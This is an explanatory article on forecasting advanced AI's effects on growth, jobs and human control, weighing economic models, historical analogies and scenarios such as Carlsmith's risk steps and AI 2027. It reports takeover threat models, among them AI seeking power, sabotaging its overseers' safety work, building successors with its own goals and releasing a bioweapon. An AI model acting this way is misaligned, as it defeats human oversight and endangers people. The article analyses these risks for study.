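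The pessimistic settings also don't change the model's basic structure. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE but warns that many of its qualitative results might be fragile if ρ changed over time. That could happen if an AI began by doing routine tasks for experienced staff and later supervised or replaced them. GATE also leaves out robots, which AI would need for physical work, and new kinds of jobs that people might do. But it also omits AI's effect on other technologies, which could make growth even faster.

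GATE does little to answer the employment part of the running question, because employment is mostly an assumption of the model rather than a result. Users choose between two extremes, one where displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks and one where they leave the labor force for good. The model also does not calculate wages. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of models like these and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as climate scientists do with climate models.

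### Multiplying the steps to a loss of control

Theorists have no comparable equation for human control, so they break the question into steps and estimate the probability of each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimates the probability of six events happening by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones do. The right-hand column shows the result of raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

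| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still be tempted to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
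| That loss is an existential catastrophe (it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential) | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 12% |

Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of these steps, yet raising the first five probabilities by ten points each would more than double the final estimate, and lowering them by the same amount would reduce it to about 2%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

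The first five steps give a 5.4% chance that people permanently lose power. The running question assumes very capable AI, so a forecaster can drop the first step, which raises the chance to about 8%. Someone who expects such systems much sooner than Carlsmith did can still use the other steps, but having less time to prepare might make the later ones more likely.

Yudkowsky, among others, has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives too low a probability for the conclusion, an error he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. One reason is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. A person who never goes above 90% for any premise will give at most 35% to a conclusion with ten premises and 12% to one with twenty, even if every premise is nearly certain.

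People may also fail to update enough when they assume that the earlier premises are true. Suppose making AI safe is either hard or easy, with even odds, and two warning signs each have an 80% chance of appearing if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each sign then has a 50% chance overall. Seeing the first would be evidence that the problem is hard, which would raise the chance of the second to 68%, so the chance of seeing both is 34%. Someone who left the second sign at 50% would get only 25%.

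Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He answers the wider objection by arguing that using fewer premises can hide how many conditions a prediction depends on. Some events do require many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't make a direct guess more accurate. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak support because he already knew the longer version's result, and he admits that the exercise probably does little to remove the bias.

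The objection justifies checking whether each probability takes the earlier premises into account, but Carlsmith is right that it doesn't justify abandoning the method. Some of his other doubts are reasons for a lower estimate. He suspects that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

### What theory has to borrow

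Theorists can work out what follows from given assumptions. For example, if AI can do every job as well as a person, companies can copy it without limit, and markets are competitive, human wages can't stay far above the cost of running the AI. Someone who expects high wages has to reject one of those assumptions, perhaps because governments will limit AI or because customers will pay extra for a human waiter.

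Forecasters can also use theory to find upper limits and contradictions. In the fixed-proportions economy, making half the tasks free can at most double output. If a forecaster accepts that model and thinks AI will never do more than half the tasks, they can't also expect AI to deliver growth of 30% a year for a decade, because at that rate output doubles in less than three years.

Theorists need outside evidence for everything else. The island's economist could look up the toll on the bridge. But economists can estimate ρ only from economies where people still do most of the work, and ρ may be different in an economy where AI does 90% of the work. The FLOP gap will be easier to estimate once AI has automated many more tasks, but by then the forecast will be less useful.

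Theory also can't guarantee that a model includes everything important. GATE's developers name robots, regulation and new kinds of work among the things they left out or simplified. They can add these one at a time and see how much each changes the result, but they can't use the model to find out whether they've missed anything else important.

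## What can history tell us?

In *reference class forecasting*, people predict a new case directly from the outcomes of similar past cases. This makes them less likely to leave something out, because the time a past project took already includes the effects of illness, quarrels, budget cuts and anything else that slowed it down, even if no one could have listed these in advance.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools with a small team. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a colleague who knew the field well how similar teams had done. The forecast that follows from the colleague's answer takes four steps:

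1. Choose the reference class, here teams that develop new school courses.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. About 40% of the teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years.
3. Treat the new case as a typical member of the class. That gives a 40% chance of giving up, and at least seven years otherwise.
4. Adjust for known differences. The colleague thought this team was probably below average, so the chance of giving up should be somewhat above 40%.

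The project took eight years. The colleague had first estimated no more than 30 months, even though he already knew about the other teams.

### Testing analogies

Forecasters often lack a long list of similar cases, so they use a few *analogies*, past cases that resemble the new one in some respects. Green and Armstrong tested whether a fixed procedure makes analogies more useful. They described eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbor's new dam. In another, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government.

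Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each case's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
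| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. In 22 cases, experts predicted an outcome that their own analogies did not support. They were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

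The study is small, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Two of the conflicts, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sports, account for most of the improvement. Without them, the average gain over unaided judgment falls from about 14 percentage points to about 5. The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and people who can think of several analogies may be better forecasters anyway.

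Even if the results hold up, forecasters of advanced AI can't easily copy the most successful experts, who had been personally involved in a similar case. Nobody alive has managed a factory through electrification or seen machines overtake people at most cognitive work.

### Seventy years of failure

History can also help forecast when advanced AI will arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the next decade.

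Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In the version he mostly uses, the forecaster expects a chance of 1/(1 + b) in the first year, where a larger b means a harder problem. Each failure adds one to the denominator. After n failed years, the chance of failing again next year is therefore (b + n)/(b + n + 1). To get the chance of failing for m more years, multiply the yearly chances:

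(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success within m years is the remainder:

m/(b + n + m)

Before any failures, this reaches 50% when m equals b, so b is also the number of years the forecaster originally thought it would take to have an even chance of success.

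Setting b to 1 gives a "neutral" prior, but it implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson rejects this prior because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The table compares it with larger values of b, counting 70 failed years since 1956.

| b | Chance in first year | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Chance of success in next 10 years |
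|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 99 | 1% | 59% | 5.6% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 81% | 2.6% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 93% | 0.9% |

Seventy failures are strong evidence against b = 1, but they barely help in choosing among 99, 299 and 999. They are only 1.6 times as likely with b = 999 as with b = 99, although the forecasts from those two values differ by a factor of six. Someone who started out giving the three values equal weight would now give them 25%, 35% and 40%.

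Forecasters therefore need other evidence to choose b, and Davidson uses four reference classes. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and derives a first-year chance between 1/300 and 1/50. He also considers all the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each of them a high chance would mean expecting an implausible number of breakthroughs within a decade, so he suggests a limit of about 1/100. He gets a limit of 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transformed society, and about 1/170 from the rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures.

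The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson gives them the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considers the ambitious technologies most relevant, but that list contains only successes. He chooses a central value of 1/300 (b = 299), within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computation. Research work and computation were growing fast, so a large share of all the trials would fall in the next few years.

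None of these numbers take into account what AI can do now. The person in isolation doesn't know that AI agents complete programming tasks that take people many hours. Davidson meant his result as a starting point, to be combined with such evidence. Suppose today's AI systems are 20 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the 2.6% becomes 35%. With b = 99 it would be 54%, and with b = 999 it would be 16%. The factor of 20 is invented, but the example shows that current evidence can outweigh 70 years of failure, and that the choice of b still matters.

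### AI as electricity

Davidson's method gives a date but doesn't predict what happens afterwards. To predict that, people usually compare AI with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare it with electricity. They call their view "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI is powerful but people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

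In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the layout had to suit the engine. Many owners first used electricity by replacing the engine with one large motor, which changed little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, often in a new building. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo to reorganize fully. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points faster than in the previous decade. If manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, that added a little over one point to overall growth.

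Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes four stages between an advance in AI and its effects on society: developers improve the models, then build products, users learn to work with those products, and organizations and laws change. Better models speed up only part of this process. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, though better equipment has existed for decades.

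This part of the comparison fits well. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to decide who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes, much as a factory owner who bought a new motor still had to redesign the building.

The comparison with electric motors fits less well where AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They take this as evidence that people adopt new abilities slowly. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. That software update removed the need for users to learn a new habit, whereas people had to rearrange factories themselves to make good use of electric motors. Laws and liability are harder to change by software update, so the case for slow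 adoption is stronger there.

So far, the economy looks as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment under 5%, and rising employment and pay for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But this is weak evidence about advanced AI. Electricity's effects would not have been visible in national statistics three and a half years after the first power stations opened either, and nor would the early effects of a much bigger change.

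Narayanan and Kapoor also don't fully accept the premise of the running question. They expect AI to far outperform trained people with good tools at only relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think self-improving AI would still face the same outside obstacles, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. So anyone who uses their comparison to ask what happens after AI outperforms people at most work is applying it where they are less confident in it.

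### AI as a new kind of growth

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to many further inventions. The microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so it could speed up invention itself.

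Some forecasters compare an AI that could do most scientific research to farming and industry, after which the whole economy grew faster. Hanson roughly estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years with modern industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold the first time and 67-fold the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every 3 to 12 weeks. The figure for foragers depends on guesses about prehistoric populations, and two jumps are very few to extrapolate from.

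Advanced AI might speed up growth for the same kind of reason that farming and industry did. Farming allowed the population to grow, industry multiplied the physical power available to each worker, and advanced AI could multiply the supply of minds. Some economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. But an English forecaster in 1700 could have doubted sustained growth of 1% a year per person for the same reason, and would have been wrong within about a century and a half.

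The speed of the change is a weaker match. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, and British living standards rose slowly for decades after the first factories opened. The steam engine belongs to both comparisons, as a general-purpose technology that took some sixty years to raise productivity noticeably and as part of a revolution that permanently changed the growth rate. A forecaster can therefore expect both a slow start and, eventually, far faster growth than today's.

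The Industrial Revolution may also be too small a comparison for AI's effect on employment. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people could turn to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what is left once machines replace brain power too. This is a good objection, but it is theoretical. In the agricultural revolution, foragers became farmers, and in the industrial one, farmers' children became factory workers and clerks. Anyone who expects mass unemployment from advanced AI has to argue that it will be unlike both.

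Taken at face value, the two comparisons lead to these answers to the running question:

| | Like electrification | Like farming and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Little change at first, then perhaps an extra point of growth a year for a decade or more | Growth eventually many times faster |
| Employment | Tasks and occupations change, but most people still work | People move to new kinds of work, if any remain that machines can't do |
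| Human control | People keep control and have decades to adapt rules and institutions | Societies that change first gain power over the others |

Neither comparison helps much in forecasting whether humans will keep control of AI, because dynamos and plows could not act against their owners. Narayanan is fairly optimistic about society's readiness for catastrophic risks, which he sums up in slides for *AI as Normal Technology* as "We have work to do but we're on track." But he doesn't base that judgment on electrification. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse concerns whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and neither did the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

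Nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison for controlling AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites them as a technology that transformed war and international relations without being used throughout the economy. That change happened within a few years, while electricity took decades to transform factories. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

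### The reference class problem

Forecasters of AI have to choose which class of past cases to compare it with, and different classes give different base rates. This is known as the *reference class problem*. Suppose the question is whether advanced AI will permanently raise the growth rate at least tenfold. Steam, electricity and computers did not individually do this, but the shifts to farming and to industry both did. A common formula for small samples, (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), gives a probability of 20% based on the first group and 75% based on the second.

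Both numbers are poor estimates, especially the 75%. Farming and industry are in their group because growth sped up afterwards, so the group's success rate had to be 100%. To find out how often a big change leads to faster growth, a forecaster would have to list every change that looked as important at the time, including writing, iron, printing and ocean-going ships. The 20% has a milder version of the same problem, since historians call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies partly because they turned out to matter so much.

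This *survivorship bias* also affects Davidson's list of 11 successful technologies. If scientists had pursued 11 other equally serious goals and never reached them, the success rate would be 50%, and the median time of 75 years would describe only the successes. Davidson tries to allow for this by cautiously estimating a 25% chance of success in 100 years, but nobody has a complete list of the failures.

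A past case may also be too recent for its outcome to be known. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the example of Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

People also tend to choose analogies that suit them. Green and Armstrong suspect that forecasters who work without a procedure stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their view. They cite the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's conclusion that American leaders based most of their early decisions in the Vietnam War on forecasts from analogies. Those who compared Vietnam to Munich in 1938 thought giving way would invite more aggression, and those who compared it to Korea expected intervention to work. George Ball, a senior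 official who opposed escalation, pointed instead to France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Khong believes that the officials really reasoned from these comparisons and weren't just using them to justify decisions they had already made, which would mean that a bad analogy can mislead even people who use it sincerely.

People who write about AI can be tempted to choose the history that supports what they want or expect to happen. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but an investor in AI companies might equally want to believe that AI will bring an industrial revolution. The same history can also be used on both sides. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Someone who expects people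 to become unemployable can cite this decline, and a skeptic can reply that people, unlike horses, can own shares, retrain and vote.

### Choosing more carefully

Forecasters can limit their freedom in choosing historical cases by deciding what makes a case similar to advanced AI before they look at how it turned out. The right features depend on the question. How fast output grows depends partly on whether adopters have to rebuild their workplaces and whether the technology can help them do it, while employment depends partly on whether displaced workers can find other jobs. The forecaster can then search for every case with the chosen features, including ones that came to nothing.

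The most relevant precedents for human control of AI are cases where people relied on something that could act against them. No past technology fits well, but people have often given power to other people who could turn on them. Slave soldiers overthrew the rulers of Egypt in 1250, for example, although most armies have obeyed their governments. A historian could estimate how often such takeovers happen and under what conditions. The estimate would still need a large adjustment, because AI systems, unlike soldiers, don't need food or sleep, and the most capable one could be copied a million times.

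Davidson recommends using several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. Green and Armstrong's results support this only in part. Experts who knew more analogies were more accurate, but accuracy fell from 46% to about 40% when the researchers combined all the analogies instead of using only the closest. Considering more cases may have helped mainly by making experts more likely to find a close match. When no match is close, as with advanced AI, relying on a single case is riskier, and the weights deserve as much scrutiny as the cases.

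A historical comparison can strongly affect a forecast even when the forecaster gives it little weight. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of economic growth above 10% a year is 2% if AI resembles electricity and 50% if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. Putting 90% of the weight on electricity and 10% on the Industrial Revolution gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, most of which comes from the comparison the forecaster considers unlikely. Another forecaster who agrees on all the history but weights the two comparisons equally would get 26%, almost four times as high.

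Forecasters could settle part of that disagreement by measuring how long companies take to reorganize around a new AI ability, and whether the delay is shorter where AI agents do much of the reorganizing. If the delay falls from years to months, they should put less weight on electrification as a precedent. They could find this out well before faster growth appeared in national statistics.

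## What do scenarios add, and how do they mislead?

A finance minister who hears that explosive growth has a 7% chance still doesn't know what a year of it would look like, who would lose their income first, or which laws would stop working. Scenario writers try to supply these details by working out how one event might lead to the next.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, pioneered scenario planning in the 1950s and 1960s by writing out how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the early 1970s. A team under the planner Pierre Wack described a future in which oil-producing countries held back supplies and prices jumped, which happened in late 1973. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits scenario planning with helping Shell come through the crisis much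 better than its competitors. The story made the method popular in business, largely through articles that Wack wrote. But it is a single success, and nobody has counted the companies that prepared for a crisis that never came.

### Four worlds, or 512

Planners in Shell's tradition often build scenarios from two uncertainties:

1. List the forces that could affect the decision at hand.
2. Set aside the predictable ones, such as the aging of the population.
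3. From the rest, choose two that matter a great deal and are hard to predict.
4. Give each two contrasting values and cross them, which makes four worlds.
5. Write a story for each world and ask how the plan would fare in it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published a set of AI scenarios in July 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* highlights two uncertainties, which are whether AI improves quickly or gradually, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Crossing them gives four worlds, in which the running question might have answers like these:

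| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Output soars, many jobs disappear, and one organization controls the AI that does the work | Output soars, many jobs disappear, and no developer can slow down without falling behind |
| Gradual progress | Most people still work, but one company collects much of the profit | Cheap, specialized tools spread, and people have time to adjust |

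The grid is easy to remember, but it has room for only two questions. This grid leaves out whether AI systems do what their developers intend, which may matter more for human control than anything in the table. Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, so nine questions give 512.

*Morphological analysis*, a method associated with the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, reduces many possible scenarios to a few. Planners list the factors and the values each could take, remove impossible combinations, and pick a varied few from the rest. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed influential and fairly independent of each other. Each is either true or false. For instance, "automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster.

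CFG's researchers then looked for contradictions between two or three factors at a time. This saved a lot of work because each contradiction eliminated every world that contained it. They judged that the American and Chinese governments would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 worlds. They also thought that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors while the American lead over China was less than a year.

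Another rule excluded worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The researchers considered these worlds plausible but less relevant to policy. Together, the three rules leave 252 worlds.

CFG chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, and readers shouldn't try to infer them because of the last rule. The researchers deliberately removed the peaceful cases involving downloadable models, so how often these models cause trouble in the set doesn't indicate how often they would in reality.

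The researchers grouped the remaining worlds into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 outside experts. Early drafts of the Arms Race scenario assumed that the competition would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published version has both endings. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

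In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. A leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run fails, and society gets used to cheap, modest AI. In the other it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use that model for a wave of cyberattacks. In reality, the record on the Epoch index rose faster than its trend in November 2026, so Plateau's dates are already wrong, though progress could still stall later.

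Unemployment is not among the nine factors, because CFG expects it to depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This simplification is questionable, because in the survey by Karger and colleagues, people who assumed the same AI capabilities still disagreed about the long-run economic effects. Two worlds with the same values for all nine factors could therefore have very different levels of employment.

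### One path in detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a single detailed story with dates and numbers, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021. In it he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips, but he also predicted many things that did not happen.

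The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 role-played games and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

In the story, AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but get much better at programming in 2026. In early 2027 they can do nearly all the coding at the leading American company, and China steals the company's best model. The company's AI systems take over more of the research, and by the end of the year they are far better than people at every cognitive task. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down, with China only months behind.

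If the committee keeps racing, the AI systems design successors that share the AIs' goals instead of people's. Robots build more robots, economic output grows very fast, and by 2030 the AI systems make the decisions and people approve them only as a formality. The AI then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, the company switches to a safer design. The design works, though the researchers have too little time to be sure that it does.

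In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland describes the compromises behind the story. A vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives critics something to disagree with. The authors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AI has in the story.

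Choosing the most likely event at every point would also have been a mistake. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any single month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always chose the most likely outcome would describe three years without an extraordinary event. But the chance of 36 such months in a row is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few extraordinary events.

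### How a century of research fits into a year

The story moves fast because AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures this speedup with a *progress multiplier*. If the multiplier is 5, a company with AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

They start from a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the job of the best programmer at an AI company, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run in many copies. They expect it to make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. They then estimate how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone, and how much AI would be speeding up research by then.

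Suppose a step would take people H years, and the multiplier grows smoothly from m to k times m along the way. The step then takes

(H ÷ m) × (1 − 1/k) ÷ ln k

years. With the central estimates in the forecast, this gives:

| From | To | People alone | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI vastly better than any researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
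| AI vastly better than any researcher | AI vastly better than people at everything | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In total, 118 years of research fit into about ten months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same research would take almost 24 years. The conclusion depends heavily on how the multiplier grows, and nobody has observed a multiplier anywhere near 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied substantially on intuition.

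AI 2027 gives readers only one date for its last milestone, December 2027. Its own simulation, which uses wide ranges instead of single numbers, gives a median of about a year from a superhuman coder to that milestone. Even if the coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, the simulation's 80% interval for the milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Grading the story

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's own predictions for 2025 with what happened. It reports that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, although the leading companies were closer together than in the scenario.

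A pace of 100% means that a quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

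That choice changes the forecast considerably. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 84%, it would arrive after 27 months, in July 2027.

The quantity that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, got one of the lowest grades, with a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain on the blog Second Thoughts that they had overestimated the speed-up at the starting point, so progress since then looked small against the original figure. They add that nobody can observe this quantity directly. Their explanation is fair, but it also means they were wrong about how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

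A reader in the same discussion argues that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. Accuracy about the first doesn't imply accuracy about the second. I find this the most useful criticism of the grading, because most of the predictions for 2025 could have come true even if the multiplier never passes 2.

When the team graded the scenario again in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement came because they stopped counting old predictions, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025. They also found clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

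### Dates that moved both ways

The AI 2027 team also kept changing its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the leap in AI ability was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by the time the team published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Alexander, who helped write the story and expected slower progress, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

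AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the story had. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

In April both moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to how useful coding agents had become.

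The largest change came in November, after METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. This implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

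Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Either the model's range was much too narrow, or METR's estimate of 1.9 is too high. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The public version of METR's study also omits the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

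In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's evidence but argues that it concerns only automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to learn other professions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

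The forecasting company FutureSearch has been more cautious throughout. In 2025, its forecasters studied the original models and predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast to 2031, partly because so many recent events resembled the scenario.

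Resemblance between a story and real events is hard to score, as the article acknowledges. In the story, the government sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers", whereas the Pentagon labeled an entire company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch treats these as parallel, and they do have something in common. But a long story contains hundreds of details, and a reader who accepts loose matches will find some in almost any year. The numerical grades avoid this problem because they rely on numbers written down in advance.

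### Why detail is persuasive

As with Carlsmith's six steps, the probabilities in a story multiply. Ten steps at 80% each have only an 11% chance of all happening, even though each seems reasonable when the reader gets to it. An eleventh step can only lower that figure, but it may make the story more convincing by explaining how the others fit together.

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. But the second group's estimate was about three times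 as high, apparently because the invasion gave a reason for suspending relations.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus calls the scenario masterfully vivid, but he finds each passage less likely than the last and sees no serious analysis of the alternatives.

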